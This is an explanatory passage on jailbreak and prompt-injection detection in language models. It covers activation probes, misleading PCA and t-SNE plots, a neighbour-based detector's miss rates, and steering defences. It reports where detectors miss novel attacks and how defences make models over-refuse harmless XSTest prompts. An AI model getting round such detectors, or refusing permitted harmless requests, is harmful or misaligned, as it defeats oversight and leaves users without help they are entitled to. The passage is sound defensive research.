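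Both findings can be true for the same model, because different kinds of jailbreak can share a movement in one direction and still end up far apart in all the others. Wei and colleagues used a single dataset to calculate a direction from the mean of the refused inputs to the mean of the jailbroken ones. They then measured how far adding an image moved other inputs along it. Jailbroken inputs moved farther than refused ones in every setting they tested, while harmless inputs barely moved.

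### How a separate region can look like a midpoint

A single probe can fail to distinguish a borderline request from a jailbreak. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for harmfulness and another for refusal, each ranging from 0 to 4. A probe measures a request's position t along the line from ordinary harmless requests at (0, 0) to refused harmful ones at (4, 4).

| Made-up request | Harmfulness | Refusal | Place on the line |
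|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused harmful request | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Borderline request | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Successful jailbreak | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Over-refused harmless request | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last three requests get the same score, but only the borderline one lies between the two groups. The jailbreak is as harmful as the refused request, and the over-refused request is as harmless as the ordinary one. The formula for t can be rewritten to show why this happens:

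t = ½ + (‖z − μ_0‖² − ‖z − μ_1‖²) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_0‖²)

A score of 0.5 therefore shows only that the request is equally far from both means, as with the tied points in the five-point example. Distance from the line again distinguishes the borderline request, which is on the line, from the other two, which are both 2.8 away. Telling those two apart requires a second probe. AdaSteer, one of the defences that Dang and colleagues tested, measures two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness.

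Plots in two or three dimensions can mislead in a similar way. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the plotted points vary most and discards the rest. If jailbreaks differ from other inputs mainly in a discarded direction, the plot can show them between two groups or on top of one. Also, at most four groups can be equally far apart in three dimensions, so if seven jailbreak families and the harmless inputs were all equally separated in the full space, the plot would have to show some pairs closer together than others.

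This kind of projection can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it, so a gap in the plot is a real gap in the full space, whereas an overlap may be an artefact. The separation that Wei and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence than the overlap in the plots by Dang and colleagues. This doesn't apply to the t-SNE maps that Dang and colleagues also used, because t-SNE can stretch distances as well as shrink them.

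### Detecting attacks from their neighbours

A detector that compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the full space avoids some of these errors, and it doesn't require attacks to lie in one region. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built such a detector for jailbreaks and for *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker places in a model's input to override those of the application. It works in four steps:

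1. Run a model on about 65,000 labelled inputs, of which roughly 20,000 are attacks, and store the last token's activations at each layer.

2. Run the model once on a new input, without generating a response. At each layer, find the 3 to 11 stored examples whose activations point in the most similar direction, and calculate the share that are attacks.

3. Average these shares over a range of layers.

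4. Flag the input if the average reaches a threshold. For each model, and separately for text and images, Azov and colleagues chose the settings that missed the fewest attacks while flagging no more than 0.1% of the harmless validation inputs.

The table shows the error rates on new test data.

| Model | Text attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Image attacks missed | Harmless images flagged |
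|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.2% | 6.0% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 34.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 60.1% | 0.2% | 71.8% | 0.0% |

The false-alarm rate reached 6.0% on Gemma's texts and 10.7% on Phi's images, far above the limit of 0.1%, because the test inputs came from different sources than the validation inputs. The miss rate also depended on the type of attack. With Gemma, the detector missed all 140 image attacks from one collection but only 1% of those from another. A neighbour-based detector can recognise many separate regions, but only if its stored examples cover them. It gives an attack in a new region the label of the nearest stored examples.

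For text, having a model judge the request worked better than comparing it with its neighbours. GPT-4.1 Mini, as the judge, missed 7% of text jailbreaks and 1% of text injections, with almost no false alarms. It did worse on images, missing 33% of jailbreaks and 23% of injections, while the neighbour-based detector with Phi missed none. The judge also has to generate an answer for every input.

In two-dimensional plots of the activations, text attacks overlapped considerably with harmless text, whereas image attacks formed clearer groups. But the plots mainly showed the difference between text and images, so differences within text were hard to see. Azov and colleagues also took the activations from a layer they had chosen for its performance on images. The detector, which used the full set of activations, caught two thirds of the text attacks with Phi and flagged only 3 of 600 harmless texts.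 Most of the attacks therefore had mainly other attacks as neighbours, so the overlap must be smaller than it looks in the plots.

The test provides little evidence about borderline requests, because its harmless texts didn't include XSTest. The validation data included 250 XSTest prompts among its 14,292 harmless texts. The 0.1% limit on false alarms allowed at most 14, so the detector can't have flagged more than 6% of the XSTest prompts. However, Azov and colleagues chose the threshold using those same prompts. The thresholds for text were between 0.61 and 0.85, so an input whose neighbours were half attacks and half harmless would pass as harmless.

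### Predicting and changing the outcome

A request's position can also help predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave Llama 2 13B the same 50 jailbreak prompts under six conditions, one without a system prompt and five with ordinary system prompts that described a personality. The success rate ranged from 6% to 38% across the conditions. A probe on the last input token's activations, recorded before the model answered, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer.

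These scores may be somewhat too high, since each jailbreak appeared six times and the probe could have learnt which ones tend to work. A harder test used system prompts that assigned roles such as maths teacher and were not in the probe's training data. The AUROC fell to 0.890, which is still high. This partly supports the prediction claim, because the activations contain information about the outcome. But, as with the classifier that detected ambiguous questions, the probe's direction does not necessarily run between harmful and harmless requests. A fair test would also compare the probe with a simpler signal, such as the probability that the model assigns to the first word of a refusal.

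Park and colleagues don't claim that position along their direction causes jailbreaks to succeed. Changing the system prompt changed both the position and the success rate, but it also changed everything else the model computed from that prompt.

Defences that alter activations directly come closer to a causal test. Dang and colleagues compared several on Llama 3.1 8B. InferAligner pushes the activations of inputs it selects towards refusal by adding a fixed safety direction. It raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked from 38% to 72%, but it also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused from 7.2% to 24.4%. AdaSteer, which uses two directions, blocked 92% of the jailbreaks and refused only 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, though, it raised refusals on OKTest from 6% to 13%.

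Some changes to activations may break the model. Dang and colleagues' own defence weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream. When the change was made at layer 12, Llama refused 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. When it was made at the last layer, Llama refused between 96% and 99%, depending on which layer triggered the change. No later layer can correct a change made there, so many of these "refusals" could be garbled text.

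Wei and colleagues made a more selective change, removing only the part of an image's effect on the representation that lay along their direction from refused to jailbroken inputs. They report that this made the models considerably safer without harming performance on ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that position along that direction affects whether a model refuses.

In LLaVA, the jailbroken inputs lay on the harmful side, and removing the shift moved them back towards the refused group, not out of a gap. This result therefore isn't evidence that the space between harmful and harmless requests is dangerous. These studies haven't even tested whether over-refused requests lie in that space. Testing this would require measuring harmfulness and refusal separately for a set of borderline requests that people have labelled, then comparing error rates between requests halfway on both measures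 and requests halfway on neither.
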